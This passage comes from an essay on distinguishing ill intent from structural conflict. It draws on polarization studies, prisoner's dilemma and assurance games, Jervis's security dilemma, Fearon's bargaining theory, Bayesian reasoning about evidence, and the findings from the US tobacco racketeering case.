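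| Study | Opponents' unintelligence | Opponents' immorality |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives in general | 4.44 | 3.67 |
| How each side voted on six amendments in North Carolina | 4.18 | 3.19 |
| Representative national sample | 4.35 | 3.98 |
| Democrats' and Republicans' views of each other, and guesses about those views | 4.87 | 4.18 |

Both liberals and conservatives rated their opponents as more stupid than evil, contrary to the old saying that conservatives think liberals are stupid while liberals think conservatives are evil. The gap between the two ratings is smallest in the representative sample, which is the best guide to the country as a whole. The ranking may also depend on the wording. Hartman and colleagues cite a Pew poll in which 55% of Republicans called Democrats more immoral than the average American, while 36% called them more unintelligent. Among Democrats,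 47% called Republicans more immoral and 38% called them more unintelligent.

The findings about hatred and stupidity are compatible because the researchers asked participants different questions and gave them different answer choices. Waytz and colleagues let participants choose only between love and hate, so nobody could answer that the other party fights out of confusion. They also asked about a party in conflict, whereas Hartman and colleagues mostly asked about liberals and conservatives as groups or about the average member of a party. A Democrat can consistently believe that the average Republican is gullible and that the Republican party is driven by hostility to Democrats when the parties fight.

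Hartman and colleagues also found an asymmetry. Participants in their representative sample may have seen their opponents as more stupid than evil, but they still rated them as much more immoral than their own side (3.98 versus 1.89).

Neither set of ratings measures ill intent very well. If Firm A's managers were devoted to their staff and knowingly let some customers fall ill to save the staff's jobs, they would score high on love and still have ill intent. Managers who loathe the campaigners but believe the product is safe would score high on hatred without having ill intent, so the campaigners could be right that the managers hate them and still be wrong about what the managers knew. The rating for "willing to harm others" comes closer to measuring ill intent, but Hartman and colleagues averaged it with five other insults.

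### How reasonable people get there

People can misjudge an opponent's motives without wanting to. One way is through naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, set out how this leads from disagreement to suspicion:

1. I see this issue as it really is.
2. Other reasonable people with the same information will therefore see it as I do.
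3. This person doesn't, so something about the person must be distorting the view. It may be a personality trait, or a bias such as self-interest or pressure from peers.

The people in the argument find it hard to escape because they check themselves for bias by introspection and usually find none. They trust their own introspection but give little weight to other people's. If Firm A's research director searches her conscience and decides that her bonus didn't affect how she read the tests, she will be reassured but the campaigners won't. The same happens in reverse when the campaigners insist that they aren't campaigning for donations.

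The third step of naive realism can just as well end in "they're irrational" as in a charge of malice, and Hartman and colleagues cite naive realism as one reason to expect that partisans will think each other stupid. But when opponents are plainly clever and stand to make money, like Firm A's managers, self-interest is the explanation that comes to mind most easily.

People can also misjudge what their opponents know. The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of setting aside one's own knowledge when imagining the thoughts of someone who lacks it. Campaigners who have spent months with a toxicology report may forget that Firm A's sales director has never opened it, and ask how she could sell the product knowing the findings. In the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, they would be mistaking negligence for recklessness or knowledge.

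Beattie and Beattie (2023), in *Political polarization*, looked for this effect in politics with five studies, and the results are mixed:

- **News stories.** In Hong Kong during the 2019 protests, supporters of democracy called stories from their own side's media "common knowledge" 71% of the time. Among supporters of the establishment the figure for the same stories was 39%. American Republicans overestimated shared knowledge less, and Democrats not detectably.
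- **A secret scandal.** Some of 942 Americans read an invented report of bribery in a government department, which told them that almost nobody else had heard of it. They felt slightly colder than the rest towards people who didn't want prosecutors to do more about corruption (2.27 against 2.53 on a scale from 0 to 10). Beattie and Beattie acknowledge that the report may simply have put corruption on readers' minds.
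- **One opponent.** About 600 participants each rated a single opponent, who either knew or didn't know the facts behind the participant's opinion. It made no difference.
- **Two kinds of opponent.** When 152 participants rated both kinds, they were much harsher on opponents who knew the facts (7.92 against 5.72, on an 11-point scale of harshness). Their ratings of opponents in general were close to the harsher figure.
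- **An explanation.** Two hundred participants read about an opponent who didn't know their facts. Those who also read a short explanation of how gaps in knowledge cause disagreement liked her more (5.22 against 4.40 out of 10).

The ratings of informed and ignorant opponents suggest that people treat an unspecified opponent as an informed one. But asking participants to rate the two side by side encourages them to distinguish between them, and participants who saw only one opponent made no such distinction. Beattie and Beattie did not preregister any of the studies. The curse of knowledge plausibly makes people harsher, but the evidence that it does so in politics is still thin.

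Hostile attribution bias is the tendency to read hostile intent into ambiguous acts, and it can occur without a disagreement or a gap in knowledge. Much of the research on it concerns children. Researchers describe a mishap, such as a ball hitting a child in the back, and ask why it happened. Aggressive children are more likely than others to answer that someone did it to be mean. The bias varies from person to person, so campaigners with the same information may disagree about the same act. If Firm A cancels a meeting an hour beforehand, one campaigner will assume somebody is ill and another will assume the firm is toying with them. Intentionality bias would make both think the cancellation was deliberate, whereas hostile attribution bias adds the belief that it was done out of spite.

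Waytz and colleagues add a simpler possibility, that each side sees a biased sample of the other's behavior. People mostly express affection within their own group and anger in front of their rivals. The campaigners see Firm A's managers at hostile press conferences, but never at home worrying whether four hundred employees will have jobs in the spring.

### What corrections achieve

If people are wrong about their opponents, telling them the truth ought to help. Alam and Gill (2026), in *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, explain why with the example of a man who interrupts a woman. We blame him because we assume he doesn't respect women. When we learn that he is deaf in one ear and didn't hear her speaking, we blame him less for the same interruption because our belief about what was in his mind has changed.

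Hartman and colleagues found that people exaggerate how stupid and immoral each party thinks the other is. Partisans also underestimate their opponents' basic decency. Puryear reports in *Overestimation of Opponents' Immorality Fuels Political Divide* that 202 people in the southeastern United States became less likely to dehumanise a political opponent after learning that the opponent condemned basic moral wrongs. They also became slightly more interested in joining an organisation that brings the parties together.

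Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, tried 25 short online treatments on 32,059 Americans, and 23 of them reduced animosity towards the other party. The most effective lowered it by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, from a starting level of about 68. The treatments that reduced animosity most introduced sympathetic people from the other party or stressed a shared identity. Correcting mistaken beliefs worked best for reducing support for undemocratic practices and for partisan violence, but no treatment lowered these by more than 5.8 and 2.8 points respectively.

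Even those gains are in dispute. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, argue that the effects of corrections are less robust and consistent than other researchers had hoped. According to the journal's summary, *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization* (2024), participants accepted the corrected figures about the other party but did not change their own support for undemocratic practices. The researchers also showed some participants false statistics that made the other party look worse than they had thought. Those participants believed the statistics too, but became no more hostile. The second result is more telling, because hostility that doesn't rise when people think worse of their opponents can't depend very closely on those beliefs.

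Corrections had very small effects in Brazil as well. Around the 2022 election, researchers told supporters of Lula and Bolsonaro what the other camp really thought about issues such as abortion and the Amazon. *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information* reports that this narrowed the gap between the camps' own views on those two issues by about 0.04 to 0.05 in standardised terms, and had similarly small effects on feelings towards the other camp.

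One explanation for these small numbers is that partisans blame each other largely for views the other side really holds. A Democrat may overestimate how many Republicans would excuse violence but be right that most of them want fewer restrictions on guns. Correcting the overestimate removes that grievance but not the one about guns. Alam and Gill (2024), in *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, tried to soften grievances over real differences by explaining where such views come from. They told Democrats about Sabrina, a young Republican raised in an evangelical home, and said that everyone's politics have some such history. Average animosity was 79 out of 100 among those who read this and 82 among those who didn't.

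The effects also fade. In *Why Depolarization is Hard*, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025) combined 77 treatments of various kinds from 25 studies. The average treatment shifted animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the shift decayed within two weeks. In *Durably reducing partisan animosity through multiple scalable treatments*, Hall, Solomon and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about giving people several treatments.

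Conversation reduces hostility more than information does. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports an experiment in which a discussion with someone from the other side raised sympathy for that side by 1.19 points on an 11-point scale, though the benefit was smaller when the two participants disagreed. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* reports that American partisans who talked across party lines about their perfect day warmed to the other party by enough to reverse roughly two decades of growing dislike, but the effect was gone within three months. Olson (2025) writes in *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* that the researchers behind the 2025 review still regard real dialogue as the most effective tool available, but admit that it is difficult to provide on a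 large scale.

Scale matters less to the campaigners, who are dealing with one company and could talk to a dozen managers. The effect of one friendly meeting will probably wear off, and a fact sheet about the managers' good intentions probably won't have much effect.

### When the opponent really is hostile

People who feel hated are sometimes right. Lees, Cikara and Druckman (2024), in *Why partisans feel hated*, compared how warmly Americans thought the other party felt towards theirs with how warmly it actually felt, before and after the 2020 presidential election. Participants were accurate on average before the election. Afterwards they were too pessimistic, with a median error of about 7 points out of 100, partly because real dislike had eased while they thought it had grown. But each party's actual warmth towards the other was only between 17 and 23 out of 100 throughout, so even people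 who exaggerated the dislike were right to feel disliked.

Biased judgments of ill intent can still carry some information. Suppose a hundred firms release contested products early, and twenty of them know that customers will be hurt. Campaigners accuse fifty firms of malice, including all twenty guilty ones. Thirty of the accusations are false, so the campaigners have badly overestimated malice. But 40% of the accused firms are guilty, compared with 20% of all the firms. A campaigner who felt certain of Firm A's malice should therefore lower that confidence to about 40% after learning of the bias, not to zero. Firm A's managers can't clear themselves by pointing out that people in conflicts tend to see hatred everywhere, because guilty managers could say that as easily as innocent ones.

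## How opposition arises among people who mean no harm

Eighty of the hundred firms in that example released early without knowing that anyone would be hurt. Competition alone could have led them to do it, even if every manager would have preferred that all the firms wait.

### Two release games

Suppose Firm A and Firm B each decide whether to wait for independent tests or release now, without seeing the other's decision. The table lists each outcome's score for the managers of each firm, with Firm A's score first. The scores cover everything the managers care about, including profit, reputation and their customers' health.

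| | Firm B waits | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A releases** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm B waits, Firm A gets 3 by waiting and 5 by releasing. If Firm B releases, Firm A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by releasing. Firm A therefore does better by releasing in both cases, and so does Firm B. Both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. (Repeated play and the threat of retaliation can change the result.)

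Trust would not stop the firms from releasing early, because Firm A's managers would gain 2 points by releasing if they were certain that Firm B would wait, which is more than they would gain if they expected Firm B to release. A fine of more than 2 points for an early release would make waiting the better choice whatever the other firm did. The political scientist Robert Jervis points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that each player in this game would give up the power to take advantage of the other if the other had to give it up too. So Firm A's managers could release early while sincerely asking the government to ban early releases.

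Now change two of the scores, so that both firms like waiting together best.

| | Firm B waits | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm A releases** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, and Firm A's best choice depends on what it expects Firm B to do. Let p be the probability that Firm B waits. Firm A's expected scores are:

waiting: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

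releasing: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Waiting is better when 4p is greater than 1 + 2p, that is, when p is above one half. If Firm A's managers put the probability at 0.6, waiting is worth 2.4 and releasing 2.2, so they wait. If a rumour that Firm B has booked advertising lowers their estimate to 0.4, waiting is worth 1.6 and releasing 1.8, so they release, even though what they want has not changed.

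Jervis explains the same problem with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters will all eat well if they stay at their posts and trap a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter might doubt a companion who doesn't understand the plan, can't resist rabbits or distrusts somebody else in the group. Voicing that doubt makes matters worse, because the others now have reason to think the doubter will leave. By the same logic, campaigners who tell the newspapers that Firm B's managers can't be trusted might push Firm A into releasing.

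How much someone would lose by being let down matters as much as trust. Jervis writes that a starving hunter is likely to take the rabbit even if he has great faith in his colleagues. If waiting alone would bankrupt Firm A, and so scores −6 instead of 0, its managers should wait only if they are more than 87.5% sure that Firm B will wait too. Reducing the loss has the opposite effect. Jervis gives the example of a proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He expected this to make them more likely to stay, because they would no longer have to rush to leave before everyone else did. If an insurance fund raised Firm A's score for waiting alone from 0 to 1, waiting would be the better choice as long as there was any chance that Firm B would wait too.

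Motive still matters in these games, because the scores depend on what the managers care about. Managers who would be ashamed to put customers at risk might score releasing alone at 3 and waiting together at 4, which puts them in an assurance game. More callous managers with the same debts and the same rival might score them at 5 and 3, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone applying the substitution test to Firm A should therefore recalculate the scores for well-meaning people in its position.

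### The security dilemma

A rival's attempts to protect itself can also cause fear. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described groups that live alongside each other with no authority above them. Each fears attack by the others and gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and no group ever has enough power to feel safe. Herz called this the security dilemma and thought it affected individuals as well as groups.

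The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield (1950) wrote that people in the middle of a fight see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, a historian often finds that both sides were half right, one perhaps too wilful and the other too proud, and that they were caught in a "terrible predicament". Butterfield accepted that perfect saints would hardly have come to blows, but thought that an ordinary amount of greed and wilfulness was enough to cause a conflict. That is a sensible standard for the substitution test too. The imagined replacements at Firm A should be decent people with ordinary ambitions, since hardly anyone could pass a comparison with saints. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), Butterfield argued in a 1951 book that statesmen had no prospect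 of overcoming their mutual suspicion.

Jervis defines the security dilemma as the problem that many of the means by which a state tries to become more secure make other states less secure. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that could do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Ramsay MacDonald, explaining Britain's interwar policy on naval disarmament, said that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure." Jervis thinks the problem was the effect of British policy on Japan, whatever the British wanted.

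Something similar could happen between the campaigners and Firm A. Suppose the campaigners collect leaked documents to use in their defense if the firm sues them for libel. The firm's lawyers hear about the documents, conclude that the campaigners are preparing to sue, and stop letting staff talk to them.

However, the dilemma should usually be milder among companies and campaigners than among states. Jervis notes that people living under a government can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but criminals. Similarly, Firm A can insure itself against lawsuits without frightening Firm B, and it can go to court if someone breaks a contract. The comparison with states works best where the law is absent, slow or unclear, as it may be for a new product that regulators don't yet understand.

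### Two diagnoses with opposite remedies

Frightened people and aggressive people can behave in the same way, but the same response may not work on both. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) contrasts two models of how wars start. In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences, but they exaggerate each other's hostility, rely on threats and neglect conciliation. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight, and may take their offers of compromise as a sign of weakness.

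MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, notes for a course on American foreign policy, argues that conciliation is safer than punishment if the spiral model applies, while threats are safer than concessions if the deterrence model does. The notes add that sometimes either approach will work and sometimes neither will. The choice matters most when one would succeed and the other would make things worse.

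Jervis argues that supporters of the two models disagree much more about the adversary's intentions than about how conflict works in general. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), he criticised spiral theorists of the Cold War for assuming, with little or no evidence, that the Soviet Union acted aggressively out of fear of the West. A campaigner who says "shouting at Firm A will only make it defensive" may be making the same kind of assumption. The advice is good if the managers are frightened, but they may instead be testing how much they can get away with.

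The MIT notes list several things to check before choosing:

- **Aims.** Does the other side want more than it admits, and does it think of itself as an aggressor? Threats are safest against an aggressor who knows it is one. Conciliation may be safer with an aggressor who doesn't, which could include managers who have deceived themselves about their product.
- **Legitimacy.** Is the demand fair, and does the other side believe it is? Giving in to an unfair demand sets a wider precedent.
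- **Strength.** A strong opponent is more likely to conclude that its threats won the concession.
- **What the concession can buy.** If the campaigners accept a trial release in one city and Firm A spends the revenue on lobbying, they have paid for the next fight against them.

A conflict can escalate even when the spiral model doesn't apply. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly serious threats through the 1930s, but Jervis thinks these mostly revealed goals that had been incompatible from the start. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominating China, and the United States would rather fight than let it succeed. The two world wars also don't neatly fit the models associated with them. Jervis believes that Britain and France would have fought Hitler even if each side had read the other correctly, and that states may have judged one another's intentions fairly accurately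 before 1914.

Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. One reason is that people who know they are peaceful assume everyone else knows it too. Richard Perle, a former American assistant secretary of defence, argued that the United States should build up its arms if in doubt about Soviet intentions, since the worst outcome would be some wasted money. His argument leaves out the possibility that the build-up would frighten a peaceful Soviet Union. Campaigners can make the same mistake by assuming that harsh accusations will stop Firm A if it is guilty and do no damage if it is innocent.

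Jervis recommends policies that won't fail disastrously if the guess about the other side's intentions is wrong. Such policies combine firmness and threats with reassurance and a believable willingness to consider the other side's interests. He admitted in 1988 that neither politicians nor academics had fully worked out how to do this.

### Why the parties don't simply make a deal

Firms A and B would both rather wait together than release together, yet they don't agree to wait. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, examines the same puzzle among states. War destroys lives and resources, so two states that fight could both have done better by agreeing to the same result beforehand. Fearon doesn't think the security dilemma solves the puzzle, because it doesn't explain why two frightened states can't find a bargain.

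One obstacle to settlement is private information. Fearon notes that the argument parallels economists' work on lawsuits. Suppose Firm A's customers claim $100 million, and a trial would cost each side $20 million. If both sides think the customers have an even chance, the customers expect to gain $30 million from a trial (half of 100, minus 20), and Firm A expects to lose $70 million (half of 100, plus 20). Any settlement between those amounts is better for both than a trial. But if each side has private evidence that makes it 90% sure of winning, the customers won't accept less than $70 million and Firm A won't pay more than $30 million. With these costs, no settlement is acceptable to both sides once each puts its own chance of winning above 70%.

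Showing each other the evidence might fix this, but both sides also want a good settlement, which gives them a reason to hide weaknesses and exaggerate strengths. Fearon uses a simple model to show why talk may achieve nothing. If one state would seize less territory when the other said it was willing to fight, the other would say so whether or not it was true, and the first would learn nothing. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on Germany's leaders because they knew that Russia had reason to bluff. Their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

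For a signal to be informative, sending it has to involve a loss or risk that a bluffer wouldn't accept. Mobilising troops can qualify, but it also creates a risk of war. Firm A has a similar problem if its managers truthfully say that a six-month delay would ruin the firm. Managers who could easily afford the delay would say the same thing, so the campaigners can reasonably doubt it. The managers will then feel that the campaigners don't care whether the firm survives, and the campaigners will feel that the managers are stalling, even though nobody has lied.

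Fearon's other main obstacle is commitment. A bargain that would benefit both sides is out of reach if one of them would have an incentive to break it later. In the prisoner's dilemma, both firms would gain from keeping a mutual promise to wait, but each would gain more by breaking it. In the assurance game, neither firm would want to break the promise if it expected the other to keep it, but the promise still isn't good evidence that a firm will wait. Firm B would promise to wait even if it secretly planned to release, because it would score 3 if Firm A waited and 1 if Firm A didn't. Even an honest promise may not last because, as Jervis points out, leaders can't bind their successors or be sure that they won't change their own minds.

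States have no court that can hold them to such promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's argument to states competing to build superintelligent AI. Its author considers commitment problems the more important of Fearon's two obstacles in that case. Firms A and B, by contrast, could sign a contract with a heavy penalty for early release. But competition law may forbid rivals to agree on release dates, in which case a regulator would have to impose the delay.

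### Harm that no member chose

The example so far treats Firm A as one person with one set of preferences. Real companies delegate, and people who each do a defensible job can together produce a result that none of them would have approved.

Suppose Firm A divides a product's safety review among ten teams, and each team may approve its part if the chance of a serious defect is no more than 2%. Each team finds a risk of exactly 2% and approves. If the risks are independent, the chance that the product has at least one serious defect is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Nobody decided that 18% was acceptable, and perhaps nobody calculated it.

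Information can also get lost as it passes up an organization. A tester reports two worrying results that she hasn't been able to reproduce. Her manager, who has been told to pass on confirmed faults, leaves them out of the summary. The board asks whether there are any confirmed faults, is truthfully told there are none, and sets a release date. The sales staff then tell customers that the tests found no problems. They believe this, though it is false, and the tester who knows better never hears them say it.

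Loyalty to a department can also create opposition, even among people who have the same information. Jervis describes an experiment by Dearborn and Simon, who gave executives from sales, accounting, production and other divisions identical data about a company and asked what would be best for the company as a whole. The executives' answers heavily reflected their own departments' perspectives.

Outsiders rarely see any of this. Jervis proposes that people generally see others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are, because they know only the final decision and look for a rational explanation for it. They do this even when they know such an explanation wouldn't fit their own side's decisions. He cites a study of labour disputes in which managers and union members each tended to believe, wrongly, that the other side took its orders from headquarters. The campaigners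 might make the same mistake about Firm A's false sales pitch and call it a deliberate lie by the firm.

Firm A can just as easily misread the campaigners. In the late 1880s, the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands provoked each other. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's provocations were official policy. If a volunteer ignores the campaign's instructions and threatens one of Firm A's managers, the firm will probably blame the campaign's leaders, who may not know about the threat.

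### Sincere differences of value

Some disagreements would remain even if both sides had perfect information and a binding contract. Suppose Firm A's research director and the campaigners agree that releasing now, instead of after a year of tests, will spare a thousand people from an illness and injure ten others. She thinks waiting would sacrifice the thousand. The campaigners think nobody may expose people to a risk of injury without telling them. Neither side has its facts wrong or wants anyone hurt.

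Well-meaning people could take either side of this, as with the clash of worldviews in *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, so it isn't quite structural conflict. But positions often select for values. If Firm A hires only people who believe in the product, and promotes the most enthusiastic, anyone who could realistically replace the research director would probably agree with her. Differences of value also make the other sources of conflict worse. Jervis notes that losing does more harm when the opponent has very different values, which gives each side more reason to be afraid.

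People may give up on compromise too early in these disputes. Fearon considers the idea that some issues can't be divided, with abortion as a possible example, but doesn't find it wholly convincing. Most disputes have several parts, and the parties can trade one for another, take turns or even draw lots. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible issues are really commitment problems. Drawing lots would settle any dispute if the loser could be relied on to accept the result. Firm A could offer its product only to volunteers who have read the test results, which would help some of the thousand and meet the campaigners' objection about consent. The campaigners would then have to trust the firm not to quietly extend sales to everyone else.

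### When responsibility returns

Firm A's managers can conveniently say that the market forced them, but critics of structural explanations object that some people who say this built the market or lobby to keep it as it is. The firm's investors may be impatient because its founders promised them a quick release, and its lobbyists may have helped defeat a law that would have made both firms wait. If so, an explanation that starts with the competition between the two firms leaves out the decisions that matter most.

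The objection is good, but it doesn't establish ill intent. The campaigners have to ask what the managers knew on the day of the release, and also what the founders knew about the danger when they promised speed.

Firm A's lobbying is more revealing. If its managers really are trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, they should welcome a rule that makes both firms wait, since it would raise their score from 1 to 3. If they blame competition but oppose such a rule, they are either in a different game from the one they describe or content with the result. But they might honestly object to a particular bill, for instance because it exempts Firm B. The campaigners can check by asking the managers which rule they would support.

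The managers are also responsible for any choices the structure didn't require. Competition might explain why they released the product two months early, but not why they left a warning off the label if printing it would have cost almost nothing and lost few sales.

Both release games also leave out the customers. The firms appear trapped because both would prefer to wait, but a race can also suit both firms while harming customers. Fearon sets aside a similar class of wars, in which leaders benefit while soldiers and citizens suffer. If Firm A's managers collect their bonuses either way and only the customers fall ill, the managers can't claim to be victims of the race. The campaigners can treat them as opponents on that basis without calling them evil.

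Responsibility also depends on who could change the arrangement. A junior tester who can't change the reporting rule she works under bears little responsibility compared with the board that wrote it and could rewrite it at its next meeting.

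## What evidence separates ill intent from structural conflict

A fact is evidence of ill intent only to the extent that it is more likely with ill intent than without it. The same test applies to facts in the firm's favor. Honest and dishonest managers would both blame competition for Firm A's early release, so the campaigners learn almost nothing from hearing that explanation.

### The sums for Firm A

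Structural conflict and ill intent can occur together, since a firm under heavy competitive pressure can also lie. The campaigners should therefore compare ill intent with its absence, which covers everything from recklessness to innocent error.

Suppose the campaigners initially think that 100 out of 1,000 firms in Firm A's position, or 10%, would have ill intent. Suppose also that 90% of the ill-intentioned firms would release early, and that 60% of the others would too, mostly because they fear their rivals. Then 90 ill-intentioned firms and 540 others release early. Firm A is one of these 630, so the chance that it has ill intent is 90 in 630, or about 14%. The early release that enraged the campaigners therefore raises their estimate only slightly, from 10% to about 14%.

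Then someone finds an internal memo showing that the firm knew its safety claim was false. Suppose such a memo would turn up at 30% of ill-intentioned firms and at 1% of the others. Among the firms that released early, a memo would turn up at an average of 27 ill-intentioned firms and 5.4 others. The chance of ill intent is now 27 in 32.4, or about 83%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answers more quickly in terms of odds:

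odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence with ill intent ÷ chance without it)

early release: 1/9 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 1/6, or about 14%

memo: 1/6 × (0.3 ÷ 0.01) = 5, or about 83%

All these numbers are invented. The calculation also assumes that the release and the memo are independent within each group, so that ill-intentioned firms that release early are no more likely to have such a memo than ill-intentioned firms that wait, and the same is true of well-meaning firms. That may be wrong. A well-meaning firm with such a memo in its files would probably have waited, which would make 83% too low. The error is larger when people count the same evidence twice. If a second memo merely repeats the first, the campaigners learn nothing new from it, but multiplying by 30 again would give 99%.

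The result depends heavily on the 1% figure for how many firms without ill intent have a damning memo. Such a firm can have one if the person who wrote it never spoke to the people who made the safety claim, as with the tester whose results never reached Firm A's board. If 5% of these firms had one, the memo would raise the chance of ill intent only to 50%. Firm A's defenders would therefore help it more by arguing about how often this happens at decent companies than by offering testimonials that its managers are kind.

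Finding no memo is only weak evidence that a firm has no ill intent. If the campaigners had read every file and found no memo, their estimate of the chance that the firm had ill intent would have fallen only from 14% to about 11%, because 70% of ill-intentioned firms wouldn't have had one either.

### Six tests

The campaigners need more evidence like the memo and less like the release. There are six places to look, and each can mislead them.

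They can ask what others in the same position do. This is the substitution test with real people. The 60% in the calculation is a guess at the share of firms without ill intent that would have released early. If the true share were only 10%, the release alone would have raised the estimate of ill intent from 10% to 50%. The comparison detects conduct that the position doesn't explain. It fails if the other firms had smaller debts or more patient investors. It also fails if the other firms all have ill intent too, because the conduct would then look normal.

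They can also watch what happens when the incentive changes. Suppose Firm B abandons its product. If Firm A was only racing Firm B, it should now be willing to pause sales and run the tests. If it carries on, competition probably wasn't the whole reason, though a decent firm may also carry on, for instance because a recall would invite lawsuits over what it has already sold. If Firm A does pause, it isn't acting from spite, but it may still be willing to harm people for gain, since a manager who would knowingly injure customers for money would also stop once the incentive was gone.

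Comparing private statements with public ones is the most direct way to detect deception. But a mismatch doesn't prove deception, because the public speaker may never have seen the private document, and the document may be a guess, a joke or one side of an argument. Careful liars also avoid writing things down, so a lack of contradictions doesn't prove honesty.

Refusing a cheap way to reduce harm can be evidence of indifference. If a warning label would cost Firm A $10,000 and prevent five serious injuries, managers who understand this and still refuse are valuing each injury at less than $2,000. But outsiders often underestimate the cost. The label might cost $10,000 to print and lose the firm millions in sales, or the firm's lawyers might fear that a jury would treat the label as an admission of fault. And indifference to a mere risk is recklessness, not ill intent.

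Honest mistakes should help a firm about as often as they hurt it. If Firm A's safety report contains eight errors, each equally likely to make the product look better or worse, the odds against all eight making it look better are 255 to 1. This test detects bias, but it can't distinguish a lie from a bias nobody noticed. Staff who recheck every alarming result and accept every reassuring one will produce the same pattern without anyone deciding to cheat. Critics can also produce it by collecting only the errors that helped the firm.

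Finally, the campaigners can ask the firm to accept a check that would hurt it if it were lying. They might propose that a laboratory of their choosing test the product and publish the results whatever they are. A firm that knows its product is dangerous has more to lose from this, so agreeing is some evidence of honesty. Refusing is weaker evidence of dishonesty, because an honest firm may want to protect trade secrets or may distrust a laboratory that its opponents picked. Agreeing means little if the firm can choose the tester or withhold the report.

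### The tobacco companies' internal records

In 1999 the American government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two of their trade organisations for conspiring to deceive the public about smoking. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury in a nine-month trial that began in 2004, with almost 14,000 exhibits and live testimony from 84 witnesses. She ruled against the companies in August 2006, in an opinion with over 4,000 findings of fact, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2016).

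The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit summarised the evidence in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), when it upheld most of the ruling. In 1953 the presidents of five companies met to plan a response to public fears about smoking, and hired a public relations firm together. In January 1954 the manufacturers claimed in a full-page newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer and that more research was needed. They kept to that position for more than forty years, while people inside the companies increasingly treated the harm as a fact.

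| Subject | Inside the industry | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Philip Morris's head of research gives the company's president, Joseph Cullman, information about the risk | Two years later, in a 1971 television interview, Cullman denies that cigarettes endanger pregnant women or their infants |
| Disease | Reynolds scientists call the presence of carcinogenic compounds "now well established" | Twenty-eight years later, a Reynolds press release and advertisement call the link between smoking and disease "an open controversy" |
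| Addiction | A Reynolds research report of 1991 states, "We are basically in the nicotine business" | Philip Morris's president says cigarettes are no more addictive than Gummi Bears |
| Low-tar cigarettes | A British American Tobacco memo of 1978 explains that most habitual smokers make up for weaker cigarettes by taking in more smoke | The companies promote low-tar brands to smokers who worry about their health |

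The pregnancy row is the most damaging, because the same man received the information and contradicted it. The disease row is weaker because its statements came from different people, decades apart, and saying that carcinogens are present isn't quite the same as saying that there is a link to disease. The addiction row is also weaker, because the private and public statements came from different companies.

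The evidence of intent in this case came mainly from comparing private and public statements. The appeals court reasoned that a company's research may establish something, such as that smoking is addictive, and its internal memos may acknowledge it. If a senior executive then publicly states the opposite, a judge may infer that the executive meant to deceive, even without proof that the memos reached that executive. Kessler thought it "absurd" to believe that such senior people didn't know their public statements were false.

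Testimony from William Farone, a scientist who worked at Philip Morris for eighteen years, counts against the alternative explanation that executives who had seen the research had persuaded themselves it proved nothing. When he discussed the evidence with executives, they generally asked how the company should respond and didn't dispute that the evidence was valid. People who had deceived themselves about the research would more likely have argued with it. In 1977, a company lawyer also warned Cullman that jointly funded research had found cigarette smoke to cause emphysema, which is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that the question was open.

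The other tests provided less evidence. The government tried to prove that the companies had deliberately chosen not to use or sell feasible designs that would have made cigarettes less hazardous. It failed, although the judge accepted most of its other charges.

Comparing the companies would have been misleading, because the big manufacturers had agreed on a common position. Liggett eventually abandoned that position, admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, restricted its advertising and helped the government's lawyers. This shows that a cigarette company could tell the truth. But Liggett sold discount cigarettes and did little traditional advertising, which may have made honesty less damaging for it than for Philip Morris.

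Internal documents showed that the companies considered research on secondhand smoke risky because their own studies might go against them. They set up the Center for Indoor Air Research to coordinate and pay for such studies while making them appear independent. It would have been a mistake to treat this funding as evidence that the companies had accepted an independent check that could hurt them.

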